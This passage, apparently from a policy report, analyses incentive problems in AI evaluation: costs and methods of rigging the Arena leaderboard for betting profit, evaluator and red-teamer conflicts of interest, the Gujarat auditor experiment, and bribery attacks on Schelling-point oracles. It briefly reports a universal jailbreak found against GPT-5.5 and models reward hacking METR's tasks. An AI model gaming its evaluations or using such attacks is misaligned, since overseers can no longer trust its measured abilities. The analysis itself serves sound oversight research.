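| Fifth | 3,127 | 206,000 | $453,000 |

The real text leaderboard has since grown to more than 5 million votes, about three times as many as in the simulation, according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's tests, the number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total, which would raise the cost of moving from second to first to about $290,000. This estimate is rough because using votes on other models could lower it, the price of extra accounts would raise it, and the gap between the two leading models could matter more than either.

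Fleisig and colleagues also studied two ways of changing a model's rank without false votes, using about 100,000 real comparisons among 55 models. A voter can choose prompts on which a favoured model does well and then vote honestly. Prompting in Hungarian, for example, raised one model from 33rd place to 18th. Someone can also submit copies of a model that usually loses to the favoured one but often beats its rivals, which raised models by up to 15 places. Combining the two methods raised one model by 45 places.

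Safeguards that look for false verdicts will miss a voter whose interest affects only the choice of prompts, because that voter's verdicts are honest. Arena lets people ask whatever they like, so an honest Hungarian speaker and a bettor who chose Hungarian for profit could submit the same prompts and votes.

### The bets that settle on Arena

Polymarket's contract for the end of 2026 settles at noon Eastern Time on December 31. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the contract uses the ranking with style control off, so without Arena's adjustment for features such as answer length. If models tie on rank, the one with the higher score wins, counting any decimals the site does not display. Alphabetical order of company names breaks any remaining tie.

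Kalshi uses a version of Arena's rank that treats models as tied when their scores are statistically too close to separate. Its contract breaks ties by score, then by number of votes, then by release date. These rules give traders a definite answer, but an all-or-nothing payout can then depend on a difference that Arena considers too small to be meaningful. When the leading scores are almost equal, a few votes could decide the result.

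The trading volumes are large but are a poor measure of what anyone stands to win, partly because they count the same shares again each time they change hands. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* lists $29.0 million in trades on Polymarket's contract for January 2026. About half of that was on Meituan and Mistral, which both lost, and only $1.7 million was on the winner, Google. In June 2026, Polymarket Explorer showed $1.85 million in trades on Anthropic finishing the month in first place, while a separate contract on the best model on June 20 had attracted only $8,000 from 105 traders.

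A better comparison starts from one trader's position. In late September 2026, *Best AI Model Odds* (Humphries, 2026), a page that promotes betting offers, listed a price of 8 cents for a share that would pay $1 if Google led at the end of October. At that price, $25,000 would buy 312,500 shares. If a voting campaign raised Google's chance from 8% to 50%, their expected value would rise by about $131,000. That is far more than the $440 for an attack on an undefended site and more than the $99,000 in the table, but less than the $290,000 estimate for today's larger leaderboard.

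Even this estimate is too favorable to the attacker. Buying so many shares would push up their price, and when a share costs only 8 cents, it is usually because the company is well behind, so overturning the result would take more votes. A close race would take fewer votes, but the shares would cost more. At 50 cents a share, $25,000 buys only 50,000 shares, and raising the chance of winning from 50% to 90% is worth $20,000. That would pay for about 9,000 new prompts at $2.20 each, but in the simulation, changing a model's rank by one place within the top five took at least 10,000.

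Contracts on a new model's first score may be easier to influence, because the model has few votes and each one counts for more. Polymarket Explorer showed four contracts in 2026 on whether the next Claude Mythos model would enter the leaderboard with at least 1520, 1530, 1540 or 1550 points. Together they had about $500,000 in trades, and the model's score was between 1530 and 1540. If a model has won 600 of 1,000 comparisons against average opponents, about 36 false wins would raise its score by 10 points. With 30,000 comparisons and the same win rate, it would take more than 1,000 false wins.

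There is no documented case of a bettor manipulating the Arena ranking. In the paper that estimated the $440 cost, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, but that was in January 2025, before the 2026 contracts existed. Arena could also have missed attempts, because a careful manipulator would look much like an ordinary voter.

### Defences and their limits

When the researchers contacted Arena in 2024, it already had bot detection, limits on how often people could vote and checks for suspicious users. It was adding logins and further tests to keep out bots. These measures make it harder to create accounts and cast votes. Logins may also change who takes part and what they ask, because some people use the site differently when they are not anonymous.

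Looking for odd voting patterns gives only limited protection against vote rigging. Min and colleagues removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack by suspending users who kept giving the same response. But they found that an attacker who mixed in some ordinary votes could avoid most detection and keep most of the gain. Throwing out votes that contradicted the models' past results still left gains of six or seven places, and would also discard honest votes for a model that had improved.

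*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposed showing each user slightly altered scores. Attackers who copied the public ranking to look normal would then copy the errors too, which would make them detectable. Larger alterations make detection easier but the leaderboard less useful. Altered scores would also cause problems for the betting contracts, which need one public ranking and may be decided by a fraction of a point.

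Fleisig and colleagues suggest changing the formula so that wins by stronger models count for more. This cut the largest gain from submitting extra models to eight places, down from 15, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. They also propose countering skewed prompts by grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. Somebody at Arena would have to choose the groups, and that choice could favour one company over another.

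### Arena's own interest

Arena began as a university project. In January 2026 it announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and that it had $30 million in annualized revenue from selling evaluations, some of them to developers it ranks. Andreessen Horowitz, which helped lead its previous funding round, has also invested in the model developers Mistral and xAI. Arena also decides which models appear, how often they appear, and what developers can test before release.

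*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models and found that Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Google's and OpenAI's models received about 19% and 20% of all the comparison data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared about 30%. Arena had also stopped showing 205 models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

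Access to Arena data can give a company a large advantage. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A company that receives more comparisons learns more about what Arena's voters like and can train its next model to suit them.

Private testing can raise a company's score through luck as well as by showing which version voters prefer. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions and each receives 1,000 votes. Their scores will typically vary by about 11 points through chance, and the highest-scoring one will on average look about 22 points better than it is. Fresh votes after release would remove this advantage, but the company would still benefit from having picked the version that best suits Arena's voters. That version may be less useful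 to people elsewhere.

Arena rejected the criticism in a statement reported by The Decoder, arguing that testing helps developers find out what people prefer and that this is a good thing. It also objected that the researchers' simulations treated all of a company's versions as equally strong, which they rarely are in practice. It agreed to consider some of the proposals, including fairer rules for choosing which models to show.

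Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed with Arena's reply. Arena stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released, but Willison pointed out that this did not answer the complaint that companies chose their best result and hid the rest. A further problem had already appeared at the launch of Llama 4, when Meta's high score came from a version tuned for the leaderboard and the version it released to the public did much worse.

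Several of the critics also had a stake in Arena's rankings, because they worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete there. They disclosed that they began the study after noticing that Arena showed Cohere's model less often than others. People from Arena were also among the researchers who estimated the cost of rigging its votes. Neither connection makes the findings wrong, and people inside these companies can see problems that outsiders miss. But readers can check a count of private versions more easily than a claim that nobody has tried to cheat.

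Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, with a suggested maximum of three. Publishing every score would let readers see how much a first-place ranking depended on choosing the best of several versions, without having to trust Arena or the company.

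## Red-teamers and outside evaluators: who pays, who chooses, who may publish

The public decides which model wins on Arena, but in a safety evaluation a few specialists reach the verdict. The developer often picks them, gives them access to the model and decides how much of their evidence they may publish. Payment is the most familiar way to depend on a developer, but even an unpaid evaluator can depend on it for selection, access and permission to publish.

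### How an honest verdict becomes softer

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can get a lenient verdict even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators have slightly different standards, and each has an independent 30% chance of passing a borderline model. If the developer hires one at random, the model has a 30% chance of passing. If it sounds out all three first and hires the most favourable, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent this kind of shopping. They found that developers and evaluators usually negotiate confidential contracts case by case, and sometimes don't disclose who the evaluator was.

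A fixed fee is better than one paid only if the model passes, but the evaluator may still hope for another fee next year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit lasting several months, in which the auditors gather their own evidence, might cost $1 million or more. At $1 million, a harsh report that lowered the chance of a yearly renewal from 90% to 70% would cost the auditor $200,000 in expected revenue the next year. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist auditor could struggle to stay below that, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold. That would weaken the safeguard in an industry where auditors depend more on each client.

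An evaluator who charges nothing may still have a reason to please the company, which controls access to its next model. Access also limits what the evaluator can find. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in a test of cyberattack skills by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the larger budget. An evaluator limited to the smaller budget would report a score that was accurate for that budget but badly understated what the model could do. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

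The developer can also limit what an outside assessor examines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) how its members use outside assessors. The developers decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply to involve them. Some assessors run their own tests, while others only check whether the developer's tests support its conclusions. An assessor who only checks can truthfully report that the tests support the conclusions, even if the developer never tested for the hazard that matters most.

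An evaluator who owns shares in the audited company has a direct reason to want a favorable result. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from holding such shares but let other team members disclose theirs. Many AI specialists own such shares, and former employees of private companies can't always sell them quickly, so a complete ban might leave too few auditors. They would also let people who have recently left a developer take on a narrow technical task as subcontractors, but not lead the audit.

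The prospect of a future job is harder to police because it can influence an evaluator even if the developer never offers one. An evaluator who expects to apply for a job with the developer in two years has a reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult. They might describe a failed safeguard as "less robust than intended", which is milder but could still be accurate.

### Red-teamers can lean either way

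A red-teamer who earns money from each successful attack has the opposite incentive. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty call* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak (a single attack prompt that works across many requests) that got answers to all ten questions in a biology and chemistry test. Someone who has nine clear answers and one vague one will want to argue that the vague answer is dangerous. OpenAI, which judges the entries, has a reason to find that answer harmless, since it would keep the prize money and might avoid having to make a fix.

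Payment by results also affects what red-teamers look for. Suppose a red-teamer has 40 hours, and can either find eight variations on a known attack, worth $500 each, or look for a new kind of attack, with a 20% chance of earning $10,000. The variations would earn $4,000 and the search $2,000 on average, so the red-teamer submits the variations. All eight are genuine, but a reader who counts successes will think the model has eight weaknesses when it may have only one, and the developer doesn't learn whether a new kind of attack would have worked.

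Red-teamers employed by the developer tend to understate their findings. If a red-teamer owns $500,000 in company shares and expects a severe finding to delay a release and lower the share price by 1%, reporting it would cost them $5,000. The finding will also create work for colleagues. A salaried employee needs to find something occasionally to justify the job, but has little reason to call it catastrophic.

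These interests can affect the verdict because more than one judgment of severity is often defensible. According to OpenAI's playbook, a test that ignores the tools available to a real attacker will understate the danger, while one with too large a budget may overstate it. The UK institute's expert red-teamers used OpenAI's coding agent to build a tool for attacking GPT-5.5. They found a universal jailbreak that worked across all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. A bounty hunter could honestly call that a complete failure of the safeguards, while an employee could just as honestly call it an attack that few people have the skill to mount.

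Developers can narrow that range by fixing the criteria for success before anyone attacks the model, which is why Brundage and colleagues recommend registering test protocols in advance. Developers could also pay red-teamers by the hour and have someone with no share in the bonus grade the attacks. Alternatively, someone other than the developer could pay the red-teamers. For example, a staff member of METR, a donation-funded nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. METR reports that the staff member found several new vulnerabilities.

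If the red-teamer and the developer still disagree about a finding, the developer usually decides the matter, because it runs the bounty or decides whether to release the model. Brundage and colleagues propose a more formal process for audits. The company could correct factual errors and supply missing evidence at set points, and the final record would include its objections and the auditor's replies. An arbitrator would settle any remaining disputes, though this would help only if the company didn't choose the arbitrator.

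### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence on evaluators' incentives comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

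In the half of the study where the rules changed, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeated measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. It also reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the plants' emissions varied), mainly at the plants that had polluted most.

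Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the reforms made their reports more truthful too. This is strong evidence that the old arrangement caused the false reports, and that the improvement did not come mainly from replacing bad auditors with good ones. It is less clear which reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, pooled payment and re-checks together.

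An AI developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can drop one who reports bad news, just as a Gujarat plant could. The same reforms are less certain to have as large an effect in AI. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions with the same instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. AI evaluators often have neither an agreed instrument nor an agreed limit, so a second team might get a different result only because it used a different method. The Frontier Model Forum describes replicating a developer's tests as useful but expensive, and notes that models can give different answers to the same prompt.

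Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, so they had a reason to cut pollution once auditors reported it accurately. An accurate report on an AI model may change nothing if nobody can act on it. Assigning evaluators at random would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient one with another contract, but the field is so small that the same people would keep meeting and could still hire each other.

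The false reports in Gujarat were often fabricated. An AI evaluator who is too gentle may believe their own report, and the experiment doesn't show how well its reforms would work against sincere leniency. Paying evaluators from a pool should remove some of the pressure to be gentle. Re-checks would be less effective, because an auditor can sincerely reach the same wrong conclusion twice.

### What evaluators promise now

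Two of the best-known outside evaluators have taken different positions on payment. One of them, Apollo Research, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for a fair market fee. Apollo argues that a healthy industry has to pay its evaluators properly, but it refuses fees that depend on the result and won't take separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also removes staff with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

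METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. But it uses a significant quantity of free tokens from the companies, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. METR's arrangement comes closer to the central pool in Gujarat, but the developers still decide which evaluators to invite.

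Developers' guidance focuses on test design. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to explain which claim a test supports, what tools and budget the model had, and how they checked for distortions such as reward hacking, where a model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the test. These checks can have a large effect. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, the first result suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR's reviewers disqualified successes that relied on reward hacking.

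An evaluator who wanted to please or embarrass OpenAI could have made those decisions differently, so it helps readers to see them. But the playbook doesn't discuss who should choose or pay the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues do, and they say that banning payment by results is not enough while an auditor can still lose future work or access. They want public registers of auditors' interests and limits on selling other services to audited companies. Some of them work for METR, Apollo and the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain from a larger market for audits, though this doesn't weaken their case for stricter rules.

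### Who owned the questions in FrontierMath

Control over a test can matter as much as control over the report on its results. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that could take specialists hours or days to solve. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed only around the same time that OpenAI had funded the test.

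Epoch wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was withholding. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this access. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3 and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians.

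OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that it trained on them. But a developer that owns a test can benefit without breaking such a promise, by studying its model's mistakes, choosing between versions by their scores, or deciding when to announce a result. Epoch later tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. The drop doesn't prove cheating, because the released model was different, OpenAI may have used more computing power in its own test, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

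Keeping back 50 solutions gives only limited protection. Suppose a model can solve 25% of comparable problems that its developer has never seen. Chance will typically move its score by about 6 percentage points on the 50 problems and by about 3 on the other 250. The gap between the two scores would have to reach about 13 points before luck became an unlikely explanation. Comparing the scores would therefore reveal that a model had memorised many solutions, but not that its developer had used the test to gain five points.

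This arrangement mattered even if Epoch's scores were accurate. Epoch agreed to keep the funding quiet, so readers first saw o3's result without knowing that the company announcing it owned the questions. If Epoch had told the contributors earlier, they could have decided whether to write problems on those terms.

### METR at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a useful comparison because money played a smaller part. METR once described its evaluations as informal pilots, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explained that developers had made no formal commitments to give it access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's.

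METR assessed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. METR concluded that the models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

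Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

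The redactions leave readers depending heavily on METR's judgment. One published measure, based on benchmark scores, puts the speed-up at 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The redacted evidence might help narrow this range, but METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check which interpretation METR chose or whether another expert would have agreed.

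Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It planned to sell shares to the public later that month, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). There is no evidence that this influenced the redactions, and it's hard to say what effect it would have had, since faster progress might attract investors but also alarm regulators.

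METR was willing to criticise its host, Anthropic. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. In a private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and said that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR could make this comparison only because it was allowed to read the private version.

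METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and vague questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the earlier report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

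METR did not give unqualified approval in return for free access. Readers still can't tell from its published criticisms whether it would have been harsher if it had not needed Anthropic's cooperation. Disclosing redactions helps readers somewhat. When METR evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had removed, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said the removals had affected neither the conclusions nor the tone. In Anthropic's case, the missing material was far more important.

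Before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too closely connected to the company to do the job. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges compared this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

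Gyges also objected that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR's later criticisms weaken the charge that it would not speak up, but this objection still stands. METR can disagree with Anthropic publicly, but Anthropic can then decline to invite it back. Anthropic's own definition of independence excludes evaluators who depend on the company financially or operationally. An evaluator who needs Anthropic's data and permission to do its work will find it hard to be operationally independent.

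Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of measuring whether people could lose control of AI has no settled methods, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to verify. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If she is right, asking a trusted evaluator for a verdict relies too much on judgment that outsiders can't examine, and more of the evidence should be public so that others can develop standards. A company can fairly object that some evidence would help its competitors or people who want to misuse its models. This objection is strongest for details of training methods, and much weaker for evidence the company withholds because it's embarrassing.

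### Who should choose and pay

Under one proposal, the state would set safety goals and license private verifiers, who would compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several versions. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a developer in court without fully protecting it from liability. A similar bill failed in California.

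Supporters of licensing private verifiers argue that legislators know less about the technology than developers do, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date. They say these verifiers can hire specialists and update their tests, and that competition should push them to improve. AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers, so a strict one could lose customers to a lenient one. In Gujarat, official certification did not stop private auditors from reporting false readings. But the auditors became much more truthful after the reform while remaining private, so a licensing scheme might work if the overseer assigned the verifiers.

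AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer has to pay for the damage if it misses a danger, while a verifier loses some reputation, so the insurer has a reason to inspect developers closely and charge careless ones more. Insurers can also pass on what they learn from one developer to others.

An insurer can lose only as much as the policy covers. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays up to $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million. A safeguard that costs $5 million and halves the risk would save the public an expected $50 million but the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer has little reason to insist on it. The insurer also pays only when a court can connect the harm to the developer. Supporters could reply that a law can require more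 cover or make developers share very large losses, as American nuclear operators do. Each developer would then have a reason to care about its competitors' safety. The limit on cover matters much less for smaller, more frequent harms.

Government evaluators don't need developers' business, and they may know about threats that private firms can't learn about. The UK institute's work on GPT-5.5 shows that a public body can find serious weaknesses. A government with legal powers could also inspect an unwilling company. But governments have interests too. They may want their country's developers to stay ahead, or may depend on those developers' models themselves. Chan and Huamani note that the Trump administration had encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and an agency working for such a government might hesitate to contradict it. A law that protects an agency's budget and its right to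 publish would reduce this pressure. Evaluations by several countries would also reduce it, since those countries are unlikely to share all the same interests.

Pooled funding follows the Gujarat model most closely. Developers would pay into a common fund, which would assign evaluators and pay them the same fee whatever they found. Brundage and colleagues estimate that yearly audits of five developers at $1 million each would cost at least $5 million. They wanted progress on alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026. If the fund were voluntary, a developer that disliked a verdict could stop contributing. A compulsory fund would need a law and an administrator who favours neither the companies that pay nor the evaluators who want the work.

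Donations avoid both problems, but people who worry about AI risk are more likely to fund research on it, so an evaluator that depends on them may have a reason to keep finding danger. METR's range of donors should make it less dependent on any one of them, but not on the views most of them share.

Neither donations nor a pool would settle who may publish. METR took no fee from Anthropic, but Anthropic still decided which evidence the public could see. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board, and in some cases regulators, should receive the full report. They also suggest that an arbitrator or standards body should settle disagreements about what to redact for everyone else.

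## Schelling-point oracles: paying judges to agree

Pooled fees, random assignment and re-checks all need someone trustworthy to run them. A Schelling-point oracle is meant to work without that person. It pays judges for agreeing with each other, so they can be paid without anyone knowing the truth.

### Why agreement might lead to the truth

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York the next day if they could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal, according to *Kleros* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021), which describes a court system of that name. People expected others to think of the booth, even though it was no better than any other meeting place. An answer that stands out in this way is called a focal point, or Schelling point.

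In *SchellingCoin*, Buterin (2014) proposed using focal points to supply facts to programs on Ethereum, the blockchain he founded. He argued that the truth is the strongest focal point because people who have not spoken to each other can easily agree on what happened but would struggle to agree on a particular lie. Detectives rely on this when they question suspects separately.

His example was the price of Ethereum's currency in dollars. Voters would first publish a hash of their answer, a code that hides the answer but lets anyone check it later, and then reveal the answer. Those whose answers fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles would earn a reward, and the rest would get nothing. Later versions added a penalty. In the one Lesaege and colleagues describe, coin holders vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether it rained in Paris this morning. Voters in the majority gain 10% of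 their coins, and voters in the minority lose 10%.

Suppose a voter holds $100 of coins on a day when it rained. If the others vote "rain", voting "rain" earns $10 and voting "dry" loses $10. Nobody can do better by changing only their own vote, so truthful voting is a Nash equilibrium. But if the others all vote "dry", voting "dry" earns $10 and voting "rain" loses $10. Universal lying is therefore also an equilibrium, with the same payments.

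The truth has an advantage over other answers only if voters expect each other to report it. Williams and Peterson (2019), in *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles*, doubt that this expectation is enough. Schelling was writing about people who could not talk or make binding agreements, but blockchain voters can discuss a question on Reddit and then write a program that enforces a deal between them.

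### When an outside interest outweighs the penalty

Suppose a voter also gains an amount b if the false answer wins. Let T be the chance that the truth wins however this person votes, and F the chance that the false answer does. The remaining probability, q, is the chance that the vote is pivotal. If matching the result earns R and missing it costs λ, a false vote pays when

q × b > (T − F) × (R + λ).

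This is the earlier inequality for misreporting, with the expected loss L written out. A judge whose vote decides the result will match it whichever way they vote, so the penalty matters only when the other judges' votes have already decided the result.

The table applies this to one of three voters, who each hold $100 of coins. The other two vote independently, and a voter gains $10 for matching the result or loses $10 for missing it.

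| Chance that each of the others votes truthfully | Chance of a pivotal vote | Expected loss from a false vote | Outside interest that outweighs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | $16 | $89 |
| 75% | 37.5% | $10 | $27 |
| 60% | 48% | $4 | $8 |
| 50% | 50% | $0 | Any |
| 40% | 48% | −$4 | None needed |

The deterrent is weakest on questions where honest people might disagree, because a voter can't predict how the others will vote and so risks little by lying. In the last row, even a voter with no bet earns more by voting falsely.

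Adding voters helps a lot if they are independent. With 31 voters, each 90% likely to be truthful, a single vote has about a one in 31 million chance of deciding the result. But if many voters have bet on the same outcome, they may expect each other to vote for it, and the payments for agreement then reward them for doing so.

Voters who report a number can also cheat slightly. Buterin noted that people with contracts tied to a price could each report a slightly higher price and stay inside the rewarded range. Others who expected this would raise their answers too. He suggested rounding the price, so that small changes don't count, and recruiting voters with opposing interests.

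### A bribe that costs nothing when it works

An attacker can also give an outside interest to voters who had none. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a method that Buterin credits to the researcher Andrew Miller. Say an oracle pays $10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise, and the true answer is A. The attacker promises $11 to everyone who votes B, but only if A wins. The $10 is P, and the extra dollar is epsilon.

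| One voter's choice | Payment if most others vote A | Payment if most others vote B |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $0 |
| B, without the bribe | $0 | $10 |
| B, with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

The bribe makes voting for B pay more than voting for A, whatever the other voters do. If the voters care only about money, they all vote for B, so B wins and the attacker owes nothing. Even a voter who is sure the attack will fail has a reason to join it, because the bribe pays out if B loses.

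The attacker does need enough money to make the promise believable, and could lock that money in a program that pays automatically. With 101 voters, the attacker would lose the most if the attack narrowly failed, with 50 people voting B and collecting $550 in total. A trader with a $25,000 bet could easily accept that risk.

Two attackers may also promise bribes for opposite answers. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars* points out that, unlike in an ordinary auction, the winning side pays nothing and the losing side pays the bribes. Someone defending the truth could use the same method, but the result would then depend on who could make the larger credible promise, and the true answer would have no special advantage.

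Penalties make the attack harder to finance. If voters in the minority lose a $100 deposit, the promised bribe has to exceed $110 to cover the deposit and the lost reward. Buterin favoured a rule from Paul Sztorc, who designed an earlier oracle. Under this rule, the minority loses more as the vote gets closer and loses everything in a near tie. This raises the sum the attacker must have available, but a successful attack still costs nothing.

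Buterin explains why voters would fail if they tried to exploit the attacker by arranging for 51% to vote A and 49% to vote B. Under this plan, A would win, and together the voters would collect both the oracle's rewards and the bribes. But each person assigned to A can earn slightly more by switching to B, and if enough of them switch, B wins and the attacker pays no bribes.

People may be less driven by money than the theory assumes. Buterin observed that Bitcoin had the same theoretical weakness but had survived, perhaps because enough of the people who run it are honest that attackers can't be sure of succeeding.

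He still wanted a defence that did not rely on honesty. In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), he pointed out that an 80% vote for B looks the same whether B is true and 20% of voters took a bribe to deny it, or A is true and 80% took a bribe to say B. His fallback lets anyone challenge a result by posting a large deposit. The system then splits into two copies, each with its own coin and its own answer. Users decide which copy to keep using, which leaves liars with coins in a copy that nobody wants. Augur, a prediction market, has a similar last resort. Its token splits when a successful challenge has more than 2.5% of all tokens behind it (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, *Augur*, 2018).

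Williams and Peterson also rely on the users. In their design, the people asking the next question pay only the voters who answered the previous one truthfully. Williams and Peterson include voters' own bets when calculating whether lying would be profitable, which they say few other oracle designers had done.

These defences work when users can easily find out what happened, as they can with an election result or the weather. Williams and Peterson limit their guarantee to facts that are common knowledge. That guarantee wouldn't cover a verdict on whether an AI model is safe, because users need judges for that mainly when they can't check it themselves.

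### One dispute before a drawn jury

Kleros replaces a vote of all coin holders with a small jury and a right of appeal. It has resolved more than 1,500 disputes since 2019, according to *Private Dispute Resolution on Ethereum*. In *Accord*, Schuh (2026) adapts the design for Solana, another blockchain, and works through a hypothetical dispute from start to finish.

A client hires a developer, and a program holds the payment of 2,000 USDC, a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar per unit. The client says the developer never delivered the work, so the program files the dispute and pays 20 USDC. Fifteen covers three jurors at 5 each, and the other 5 goes towards rewarding a successful appeal.

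Accord then draws three jurors at random from people who have deposited at least 1,000 units of collateral, which the figures below take to be USDC. A larger deposit improves a person's chance of selection but still gives only one vote. (Kleros can draw the same person more than once for a case, and that person then has several votes.)

The jurors read the evidence and vote by commit-reveal, the two-step method from Buterin's original proposal. Each juror first publishes a hash computed from their vote, a secret random number and a key that identifies them. Without the secret number, anyone could hash each possible vote and see which one matched. The key stops a juror from copying somebody else's hash. Once all three have committed or time has run out, they reveal their votes and secret numbers, and the program checks them against the hashes.

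Say two jurors vote to refund the client and one sides with the developer. The losing party has 72 hours to appeal. If nobody does, the juror in the minority loses 200 USDC, and the two in the majority each receive 100 from that penalty plus 7 in fees. The client gets the 2,000 back after about four days. A juror who never reveals a vote also loses 200.

Now suppose the developer did no work and wants to bribe the jurors. Schuh prices a bribe at the juror's fee plus the penalty, or 205 USDC. A juror might demand more, since an honest vote can also earn a share of other people's penalties. At Schuh's price, bribing two of the three jurors would cost 410 USDC and leave the developer with a profit of 1,590 USDC.

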